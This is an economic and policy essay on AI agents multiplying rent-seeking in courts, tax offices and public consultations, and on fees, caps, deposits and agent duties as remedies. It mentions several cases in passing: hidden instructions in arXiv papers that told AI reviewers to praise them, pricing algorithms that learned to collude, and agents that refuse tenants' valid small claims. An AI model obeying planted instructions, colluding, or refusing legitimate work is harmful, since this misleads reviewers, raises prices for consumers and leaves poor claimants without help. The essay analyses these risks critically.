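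The longest delays have little to do with how fast officials can read or write. In 1996 the Federal Reserve let American banks count trust-preferred shares towards their best-quality capital. These shares worked much like long-term debt and could not absorb losses while a bank stayed in business. Under the international rules, such instruments could make up half of that capital, so a bank needed only $2 of shareholders' equity for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. Regulators did not reconsider what counted as best-quality capital until after the 2008 crisis, more than a decade later. Faster drafting would have made little difference, because regulators had already rewritten the international rules in 2004, as Basel II, and left that definition unchanged.

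Closing a loophole quickly can still discourage planners if schemes are expensive to set up. In the example, a loophole saves its users £240 million if it stays open for 24 months and £60 million if it stays open for six. If the schemes cost £100 million to set up, they lose money when the loophole closes after six months. But if agents cut that cost to £10 million, planners would use the loophole even if it lasted only six months.

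*Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation* (Greenwood, Hanson, Stein and Sunderam, 2018) recommends giving bank regulators the flexibility to deal with unforeseen gaming after it happens, instead of writing more rules in advance. This could close loopholes faster without adding a clause for each scheme. But firms would find it harder to predict what the regulator will accept, and would have more reason to lobby the officials who decide.

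## Agents loyal to one user and costs that fall on everyone else

AI agents can engage in wasteful rent-seeking without misunderstanding their users, lying or pursuing goals of their own. Two agents can do exactly what their users want and still leave both users poorer than if neither agent had tried so hard.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish between two kinds of AI alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *social alignment* if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. The difference lies in *externalities*, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them. A principal-aligned agent has direct alignment by definition, but may have no social alignment.

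### Two loyal agents and one prize

Suppose Anna and Ben, former business partners, dispute the $100,000 left in their company's account. Each has an agent and can expect a share of the money equal to their share of the total spending on the case.

| Anna spends | Ben spends | Anna ends up with | Ben ends up with | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
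| $25,000 | $5,000 | $58,333 | $11,667 | $70,000 |
| $5,000 | $25,000 | $11,667 | $58,333 | $70,000 |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Spending $25,000 instead of $5,000 makes Anna $13,333 better off whether Ben spends $5,000 or $25,000, so her agent can choose the higher amount without knowing what Ben's will do. Ben's agent makes the same calculation. Both spend $25,000, and each user ends up $20,000 worse off than if both had spent $5,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. By the standard contest formula, when both spend $25,000, neither could gain by spending a little more or less.

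Lawyers and their clients face the same incentive, but they have other cases to work on and get tired of a dispute. An agent told to win as much money as possible has no such reason to stop. The table also leaves out the court's costs. If a filing costs $50, Anna and Ben will submit 1,000 filings between them, and taxpayers will pay for a judge to read them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Anna and Ben's dispute is a conflict, because their agents understand each other well enough but have different goals. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites this work and notes that few tests measure how agents perform among other agents. If a developer tested Anna's agent against an opponent that always spent $5,000, the agent would win more money for her by escalating,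 and the developer would record an improvement.

### When one AI company refuses

Suppose the company behind Anna's agent caps its agents' spending at $5,000 per dispute, while Ben's agent comes from a competitor and spends $25,000. The cap reduces total spending from $50,000 to $30,000, but it leaves Ben $33,333 better off and Anna $13,333 worse off.

Anna would therefore pay up to $13,333 to switch to Ben's provider. She would gain just as much if Ben's agent were restrained too, so restraint doesn't become more attractive as more people adopt it. Even if 99 per cent of users had restrained agents, each of them could gain $13,333 per dispute by switching to an unrestrained one.

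OpenAI counts on competition to protect users. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, gives businesses that build on the models a lot of freedom, because OpenAI expects those that restrict their users too much to be "less competitive in an open market". But a company also becomes less competitive when it alone adopts a restriction that would benefit everyone if every company adopted it.

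A rule that bound every provider would leave users with no unrestricted rival to switch to. Korinek and Balwit favour applying some norms directly to AI systems, as well as to the people who operate them. They point out that a lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than individual loan officers are. Similarly, officials could examine one popular legal agent more easily than thousands of lawyers. But Hadfield and Koh note that anybody can download and modify an open-weight model, so a determined litigant could remove the restrictions.

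### Loyal like a lawyer

Many people would not want AI companies to make their agents hold back, even if the companies could. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue for agents that act exclusively in their users' interests. They contrast a representative who acts for one side, such as a lawyer, with a go-between who deals with both, such as a matchmaker. They worry that big technology companies will control most agents and use them to enforce company rules on users, legitimate or not. An agent that refused to file a user's lawful claim would be enforcing such a rule, and the company that made the agent would have an obvious conflict of interest if the claim was against it.

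Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, hope that loyal agents will protect people from more powerful opponents. These agents would defend a citizen's interests "within the bounds of the law" and assert the citizen's rights against companies and governments. One of their examples is a person whose opponent uses vexatious lawsuits to exhaust them into silence. If Ben alone could afford to escalate, Anna would end up with $11,667. With her own loyal agent, she would end up with $25,000. But Lazar and Cuéllar acknowledge in a footnote that such agents could also help people bring vexatious lawsuits.

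This position depends heavily on the law being adequate, and much of the law was written when legal work was expensive. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar problem with surveillance. When surveillance took a lot of labour, governments watched only important suspects, and legal limits on mass surveillance would have been redundant. Once AI greatly reduced that labour, new limits became necessary. Courts likewise had less need to limit the number of respectable arguments when each one cost hundreds of dollars. Lazar and Cuéllar themselves warn against assuming that people can safely delegate to an agent anything they may lawfully delegate to another person, because agents are faster, don't tire and can coordinate in large numbers.

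### Duties to courts and tax offices

Lawyers' loyalty to their clients has limits. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its purpose is not to harass, delay or needlessly raise the cost of the case. They also certify that the legal arguments are not frivolous and that the factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to. Judges can penalise violations. The rule also covers people without lawyers, so a plaintiff who signs a filing drafted by an agent is already responsible for it.

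American tax professionals have similar duties under Treasury rules known as Circular 230. They may not sign a return if they know, or should know, that it takes a position with no reasonable basis. When they give written advice, they may not consider the chance that the IRS won't audit the return. An agent with the same duty would have to judge the $8,000 tax scheme in the earlier example by its one-in-five chance of surviving an audit, however rare audits are.

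Such duties would restore some of the screening that disappeared when people stopped needing a lawyer to sue. They need not make an agent disloyal, since a user rarely benefits from a claim likely to end in a penalty.

But they wouldn't stop Anna and Ben, whose filings could all rest on true facts and reasonable arguments. Rule 11 does forbid needless expense, but each filing improves the sender's chances enough to justify what it costs them, and a judge would struggle to say at which of 500 filings the expense became needless.

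It is also unclear whom to punish when an agent breaks a duty. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need to license agents for fields such as law and finance, as they license some occupations. A government could also require each agent to have a registered person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. However, the law rarely holds people liable for things they could not foresee or control, and users are giving agents increasingly general instructions. If Ben told his agent to get as much as it could, he did not choose to send the 300th filing. As an alternative, Hadfield and Koh suggest letting agents hold assets in their own names, as companies do, so that a court can seize those assets.

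### Counting everybody's costs

An agent could also directly weigh what its actions cost other people. Suppose each agent treats a dollar lost by the opponent as an 80-cent loss to its own user. A dollar taken from the opponent is then worth only 20 cents to the agent, so each agent spends a fifth as much as before, $5,000 instead of $25,000, and each user ends up with $45,000.

This works only if both agents are considerate. If Anna's agent is considerate and Ben's is not, hers will spend about $2,800 and his about $13,900 once each has adjusted to the other. Anna will end up with about $13,900 and Ben with about $69,400.

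Considerate agents may also refuse to make claims that they should make. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $900 deposit. With an agent's help, the tenant could spend $50 to file a claim, and the landlord and the court would spend $1,200 dealing with it. Moving $900 from the landlord to the tenant adds nothing to their combined wealth, so an agent that added up everybody's gains and losses would count a net loss of $1,250 and refuse to file. If all tenants' agents did this, landlords could keep every deposit. To avoid this, the agent would have to estimate how much one tenant's claim discourages other landlords from wrongly keeping deposits.

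Such refusals would hurt poor people first. Their claims tend to be small, so processing them costs a lot relative to the amount at stake. If an agent refuses, a richer person can hire a lawyer, but a poor tenant may have no other source of help.

Some of the welfare formulas Korinek and Balwit discuss give more weight to people with less money, and the agent could do the same. If a dollar counts three times as much for the tenant as for anyone else, filing the claim produces a net benefit of $450. But the same weights could stop a landlord's agent from pursuing a poor tenant for unpaid rent, even when the tenant clearly owes it.

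Korinek and Balwit recognise the danger of paternalism, writing that an altruist who is wrong about what society wants would "become a dictator". They also accept that no general method can turn people's conflicting preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for society. They therefore propose that AI systems respect only preferences on which society broadly agrees. Competition between companies meets this standard even when it badly hurts a rival, as long as it is legal and benefits consumers.

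Most people would probably agree that nobody should knowingly bring a baseless claim, but they don't agree on whether it is acceptable to fight hard over a claim that might be right. Until society settles that question, Korinek and Balwit's standard requires little more of Anna's and Ben's agents than a lawyer's duties would.

A less intrusive option is for the agent to inform its user and let them decide. Anna's agent could tell her what her filings will cost Ben and the court, and that she and Ben would both do better if they agreed to limit their spending. If she still wanted to escalate, it would do so. This avoids paternalism, but it helps only if Anna cares about the costs to others or can trust Ben to keep an agreement.

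### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and no user or business can override them. Most of them prohibit models from contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. OpenAI's other instructions come next, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. A model should do what the user asks unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI prefers to make as many of its rules as possible easy to override.

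A tax claim that stretches a definition, or a tenth motion in a lawsuit, would not usually break any of those root prohibitions. But OpenAI lists minimising harm among its general principles, and says it will not allow people to use its models to erode participation in civic processes, a rule that might cover faked public comments.

OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agent should stay within the actions and costs the user has agreed to, and it should minimise irreversible side effects and tell the user about them. These principles mainly restrain an agent from doing more than the user wants, so they help less when the user wants to keep an opponent busy. The main changes OpenAI lists for its August 2026 update concern other subjects, such as teenagers and questions based on false premises.

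Under Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, Claude should generally put honesty, good values and avoiding harm ahead of helpfulness when they seem to conflict. This appears to give Claude more room to decline a lawful request that hurts other people than OpenAI's rules give its models. But Anthropic relies mainly on the model's judgement, and also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. A user therefore can't easily predict what Claude will do with an aggressive but lawful tax claim. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as intended.

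Experiments offer only indirect evidence of what models do in such cases. The simulations described earlier, in which a model learned to exploit loopholes, show only how that model responded to the simulations' rewards. To test the companies' rules, researchers could give a finished assistant the same lawful request many times, changing only how much it would cost other people, and record when the assistant complied, warned the user or refused.

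### Could agents promise to hold back?

Anna and Ben would both sign a binding promise to spend no more than $5,000, because each would end up $20,000 better off. Unlike people, software can make such a promise by letting the other side read its code. Hadfield and Koh describe this idea, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called *program equilibrium* in 2004.

Suppose Anna gives her agent a short program that spends $5,000 if Ben's program is identical to it and $25,000 otherwise. Ben does the same, so the programs match and each spends $5,000. If Ben replaced his with one that always spent $25,000, Anna's would also spend $25,000, and he would end up with $25,000 instead of $45,000. Neither can gain by changing programs, even if they never meet again.

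It is much harder to read a language model this way. Its behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, and on the user's private instructions. Two copies of the same model could behave differently if Ben told his to escalate in the final week. He could also show Anna a restrained agent and secretly run a different one, or hire a lawyer.

Anna can check a promise about the number of filings more easily than one about spending, because the court's docket lists Ben's filings but not what he spent preparing them. They could agree to ten filings each and deposit $15,000 apiece with a third party, with anyone who exceeds the limit losing the deposit. If Ben then broke the limit and spent $25,000 while Anna kept to $5,000, he would end up with $43,333, which is less than the $45,000 he would get by keeping his promise. But he could still spend $25,000 on making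 his ten filings better, so the agreement would do more to reduce the court's reading than to reduce total spending.

People who expect to meet again may not need a deposit. Ben gains $13,333 if he escalates once, but if Anna's agent never trusts his again, he loses $20,000 in every later dispute. Keeping the promise is worthwhile for him if, after each dispute, there is at least a 40 per cent chance of another. Hospitals and insurers easily meet that condition but still fight over bills, perhaps partly because an insurer can't tell whether a rise in complicated cases comes from a broken promise or from sicker patients.

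Strangers could rely on records of how each agent, or its owner, has behaved. Hadfield and Koh explain that such records can support cooperation because others can see bad behaviour and punish it. But agents might falsify their records, or their owners might start again under a new name, so somebody would have to verify identities and protect the records. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist for ever.

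People may also deliberately make their agents hard to bargain with. Suppose Anna sets her agent to reject any settlement that gives her less than $70,000, and Ben knows it. His best choice is to accept $30,000, because going to court would leave him with $25,000. But if he has already set his agent the same way, they can't settle, and both end up with $25,000. People have long hired tough negotiators to gain this kind of advantage, but they can choose an agent's preferences much more freely than a person's. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom".

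Restraint between rivals can hurt other people too. Hadfield and Koh report that pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets. Two ferry firms save on legal work if their agents agree not to fight a lawsuit over a licence, but if the city is auctioning the licence and the agents agree not to bid against each other, the public loses revenue. Before enforcing an agreement to hold back, a court would need to ask whether the fight would have benefited anyone else.

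## Fees, caps, simpler rules and better-equipped officials

Fees and caps are the fastest way for courts and agencies to limit the volume of easily produced filings, but they tend to keep out poor people as well as weak claims. Rivals also put in less effort when the winner gains less or decisions are more accurate, but achieving either usually requires a change in the law or more staff.

In the ferry dispute, two firms compete for a $1 million licence. Their agents produce filings for $100 each, *r* is 1, and the court spends an hour, worth $100, on each filing. The table compares the remedies by changing one thing in each row.

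| Change | Firms' effort | Filings | Cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | 5,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Court charges $100 per filing | $250,000 | 2,500 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Loser repays half the winner's costs | $1,000,000 | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Limit of 25 filings a side | $5,000 | 50 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Prize or decisiveness halved | $250,000 | 2,500 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
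| One firm clearly has the better case (*a* = 4) | $320,000 | 3,200 | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| Court reads ten times as fast | $500,000 | 5,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |

With the $100 charge, the firms still pay $500,000 in total, but half of it goes to the court and covers the cost of reading the filings. The limit of 25 filings is less effective than it looks, because firms would spend far more on each one.

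### Charging for each filing

Suppose someone uses an agent to file 10,000 small claims at $5 each, and one defendant in 25 pays $500 to settle. Each claim brings in $20 on average, so the filer makes $150,000. If the court charges $50 a claim, the filer loses $35 on each and stops. The same fee would hardly deter someone with a 30 per cent chance of winning $100,000, because that claim is worth $30,000 on average.

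A flat charge filters claims by their expected payout, which is a poor guide to whether they are justified. A claim with a 5 per cent chance of winning $40,000 has an expected payout of $2,000, while a worker's claim with an 80 per cent chance of recovering $60 in unpaid wages has an expected payout of $48. A charge between those two amounts would deter only the worker.

In 2013 the British government began charging up to £1,200 to bring a case to an employment tribunal, which had been free. Claims fell by about two-thirds. Ministers had hoped to discourage weak claims, but the proportion of claims that succeeded also fell. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented people from getting justice.

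Fee waivers matter because some people cannot pay a fee even when their case is worth it. A tenant with a 70 per cent chance of recovering a $900 deposit should be willing to pay $50, but may not have the money until payday. More than a third of the people who sue without a lawyer in American federal courts already get a waiver, so a higher fee would not affect them. Unlimited waivers would let anybody with a low income file in bulk, but a court could prevent that by waiving the fee for only each person's first few cases each year.

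Making the loser pay the winner's costs discourages weak claims more directly. Suppose a plaintiff has $6,000 at stake and $400 in costs, and the opponent will spend $5,000. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to gain $3,720. With a 5 per cent chance, the plaintiff expects to lose $4,830. But a plaintiff with a 40 per cent chance would also expect to lose $840, and would expect to gain $2,000 if each side paid its own costs. Many honest disputes are about that uncertain, and poor people are least able to afford a loss.

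The rule also makes the remaining disputes more expensive. The firm that spends more is more likely to win and have its rival repay part of the bill, so the rule works like a discount on legal work. If the loser repays half the winner's costs, the ferry firms spend twice as much as before.

Judges can instead punish only those who misuse the courts. The Alberta Court of Appeal warned in *Reddy v Saroya* that it might strike out submissions or award costs when people ignore its rules on AI, and Hamilton notes that the warning covers people without lawyers. So far, penalties have not stopped the most obvious abuse. A Florida court's opinion in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026) cites a database that by August had recorded 497 American cases of lawyers relying on material that AI invented.

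Those penalties mostly concern false citations, which are easy to prove. An agent that checked its citations could still send 500 accurate but unnecessary filings. Fines also have little effect on somebody who cannot or will not pay, such as the Californian who answered a $66,000 order with a 456-page brief.

### Limits on how much people may send

A length limit on court filings applies equally to a large company and a tenant, and complying with it doesn't require money. American federal appeals courts, for example, normally limit a main brief to 13,000 words. The limit protects the judge's time better than it reduces spending, because a rich litigant can still pay for a hundred drafts. It is hardest on people with complicated cases and on those who don't know which facts matter. AI can help the second group by condensing a long account.

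Courts can also bar individuals from filing on their own. In November 2026 Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal ordered the clerk to reject further filings from a disbarred lawyer unless a member of the Florida Bar signs them (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). He had filed more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them generated with AI. An agent could produce far more than his rate of about four a month.

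The court had issued a similar order in May against another person without a lawyer, and told him to find one for his pending cases or see them dismissed (Rumberger, *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*). That month a Florida appeals court also rejected the idea that disability law entitles people to use AI for court filings (Perez, 2026, *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*).

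Such a ban stops a flood of filings from one person, but only after the other side has paid to answer many of them. It may also apply only in the court that issued it. In the Florida Supreme Court's *Arce v. Chief Judge Timothy D. Osterhaus*, which was not about AI, a man had filed numerous cases in both an appeals court and the Supreme Court, and each had to sanction him separately. Requiring a lawyer's signature is also very hard on people who represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer. A judge could instead check each proposed filing before the other side has to answer it, which would take some of the court's time but still give poor people a way to bring a case.

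The same Florida court has criticised lawyers too. In September 2026 it warned that AI lets people produce confusing documents that delay the other side and cost it money, and said it might refer a family lawyer to the Bar for discipline. The lawyer denies using AI to write court filings, according to *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026). A rule against filings that nobody can follow would avoid disputes over AI use, because the judge would not have to find out who or what wrote them.

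Justice Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, has suggested rationing judges' attention instead. She wrote in October 2026 that judges "will not always have time to explain at length" why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, also quotes Amy Salyzyn, a law professor who has heard from judges and tribunal members that AI is adding substantially to their work. Shorter explanations save time without keeping anyone out of court. But litigants who don't understand why they lost are more likely to appeal, and may use the same chatbot to write the appeal.

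The clearest test of a cap that applies to everyone is at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators face the same problem as court clerks, although most papers are not rent-seeking. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, which generated nearly 9,000 support requests. From 1 October it limited each person to submitting two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

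In October submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The increase of about 4 per cent was slightly above the average monthly growth of the previous two years. One month is little evidence of the cap's effect, and submissions might have risen even more without it. But the cap has an obvious gap, which the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after it began. It applies to whoever submits the paper, so co-authors can take turns, and a group of ten can still post 20 papers a month. The cap also doesn't affect the many people who submit only one or two.

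The cap can also hold back good work, because it makes a scientist with three careful papers wait but not someone with two thin ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit of two, and that the amount of science posted now depends on moderators' time.

### Checking who is speaking

When officials count messages to gauge public opinion, one person using many names can outweigh many residents. After the disputed CiviClick emails, the air quality district in Southern California began considering whether to require proof that a human had sent each comment. Planning Magazine reports milder suggestions, such as asking senders for their postcode or how the proposal affects them. An agent could quickly invent a plausible answer to either question. Checking names against a list of residents would work better, and officials could still publish the comments anonymously.

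California's new law against faked participation, SB 1159, also excludes AI systems from those who may request public records, comment at meetings or take part in rulemaking. It explicitly allows people to use AI as an aid for a disability, subject to the same volume limit as everyone else. The law doesn't set a number for that limit, so a clerk has to decide whether, for example, 40 requests from one journalist are too many.

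Legislative staff for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the bill would change much, because no agency treated AI as a person anyway. Their analysis also describes the detection tools that agencies may rely on. Large AI companies must provide tools that recognise audio, images and video made by their own systems. These tools could expose a fake speaker on a video call, but not a fake email.

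Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. The First Amendment Coalition feared that officials could label an inconvenient request as AI and ignore it, and that the law would deter researchers who send the same request to many agencies. Oakland Privacy pointed out that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, and that strict identity checks would end this. Both said that agencies could already narrow overly burdensome requests.

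Another new Californian law forbids lawyers to delegate core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Keeping a human responsible for each brief may discourage baseless filings. But the law also comes close to the mandatory human approval that Max Molden expected the professions to demand, and it could keep legal help expensive for people who would be content with an AI draft.

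### Making the prize smaller

People have less reason to write clever claims when those claims gain them little. Replacing many separate claims with a lump sum can reduce the gain. The American tax law of 2017 nearly doubled the standard deduction and limited some of the expenses that taxpayers could itemise instead. The proportion who itemised fell from about 30 to about 10 per cent in a year, and those who took the standard deduction had no reason to search for more expenses. People with large genuine expenses that they could no longer deduct lost out.

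The same approach would end much of the dispute over medical billing codes. If the insurer in the earlier example paid both clinics their average of $116 for every visit, software that found more billable problems would earn them nothing extra. But the clinics would lose money on complicated patients and might avoid them. In 2018, Medicare proposed a single rate for most levels of office visit. Doctors with sicker patients objected, and officials abandoned the plan in 2019 before it took effect.

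A lottery reduces decisiveness to zero, because a better application doesn't improve anybody's chances. People then compete to get more entries. The United States used a lottery for skilled-worker visas in which an employer could enter a worker for $10. For the 2024 fiscal year it drew about 759,000 eligible entries, more than half of them for workers whom several employers had entered. The government then gave each worker one chance regardless of the number of entries, and the total fell to about 470,000. A lottery suits permits for which many applicants are equally qualified, but not decisions about who owes a debt.

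Tax law has a broader tool, the *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets officials cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement because of its purpose, even if every step fits the wording of the law. Such a rule reduces the gain from a whole class of loopholes, including those nobody has found yet. Britain's version, in force since 2013, applies when nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable thing to do. HMRC must consult a panel of outside experts before using the rule. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion.

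Tax rules that judge a transaction by its purpose are harder to game than rules that depend on exact wording. An AI system can test thousands of transactions against the text of a tax code, but it cannot predict with certainty how a panel will judge them. The same uncertainty affects honest businesses with unusual plans. A large company can pay for an opinion on what is reasonable, while a small one may drop a useful project. Tax planners can also ask an AI agent to write a convincing business reason for each step of a transaction.

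The rule also helps little if the IRS audits few users. In the earlier example, the IRS audited one user in ten, and the $8,000 tax scheme gained its user $7,360 on average. If a general rule let the IRS win every case and add Britain's penalty of 60 per cent of the tax, the average gain would still be $6,720. The scheme would stop paying only if the IRS audited more than 62 per cent of users.

### Officials with AI of their own

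Any remedy that relies on officials' judgement must therefore include more capacity for them. AI could help them find weak arguments, check citations or compare a claim with thousands of others. But software that saves time can also make serious mistakes. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often without a human checking. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the accusations made by the system alone and reversed 93 per cent of them.

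That system was much cruder than today's models, but newer tools have caused problems in court too. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations or other errors, and later said their staff had used AI to draft them. Current models would make fewer such mistakes, but their scores on the tax benchmark described earlier are still far from perfect.

An agency can use imperfect software to sort claims, but it soon loses the benefit when claims cost little to file. If an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are good, and its software correctly judges 90% of both the good and the bad ones, the software passes 900 good claims and 900 bad ones to officials. They now read 1,800 files instead of 10,000, though the software wrongly screens out 100 good claims. If AI agents increase the number of bad claims tenfold, officials receive 9,900 files, almost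 as many as they had without the software.

Faster decisions can attract some of those extra claims. A landlord may drop a doubtful $1,000 claim if a ruling takes two years, but pursue it if the ruling takes a week. The table at the start of this section leaves out this effect because it holds the number of disputes constant. Better judgement, however, discourages weak claims, because parties have less reason to file them when the adjudicator reliably recognises them as weak.

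People will also tailor their claims to the software that reads them. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. An agent could get a similar result without deception by testing a thousand drafts on a copy of the agency's model and submitting the one that scores best. The agency might then make its model judge claims more strictly, as insurers do with higher billing codes. Both sides would pay for more computing without learning anything new about the case.

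Officials could avoid part of this by asking people to write less. Denmark's tax authority already fills in most of people's returns from information that employers and banks send it. If an agency used its own records to find people who were owed a benefit, they would not need to apply, and the poorest would gain the most. This works only where the agency already has the facts, so it would not settle what a doctor and a patient said to each other.

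### Weak claims and poor claimants

The people these measures exclude are often those who most need cheap help. Sookman (2026) told a Canadian legal charity that people without lawyers increasingly rely on AI without understanding how unreliable it can be, and that courts then reject their submissions. Courts also hold them to the same ethical standards as lawyers. A wealthy company can pay a fee, pass an identity check and hire somebody to sign its filings. Rules that only make filing harder may give such companies back the advantage that AI had begun to remove.

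A deposit that claimants get back if they win or settle is better than a fee at discouraging weak claims without discouraging poor people. With a deposit of $200, somebody with a 70 per cent chance of success loses $60 on average, while somebody with a 5 per cent chance loses $190. The expected loss depends on the strength of the case, not the amount claimed. But someone with a strong case may still not have $200 to spare, and a good case can fail because a layperson presented it badly.

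Both problems are smaller if the claimant pays nothing in advance and owes the $200 only if an official finds the claim baseless, not merely unsuccessful. If the official spends 15 minutes on each claim at $100 an hour, each check costs $25. If one claim in ten were baseless and every penalty were paid, checking ten claims would cost $250 and bring in $200. People with no money would often fail to pay, so taxpayers would cover more than the $50 difference.

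Short forms would make that check easier. A form could ask a tenant for the lease, the deposit amount, the move-out date and the landlord's reason for keeping the money, with no room for ten pages of legal argument. An agent could help the tenant find the lease and leave out irrelevant details, but it could not improve the case much by writing more. The landlord would have to answer the same few questions, so an expensive lawyer would help less too.
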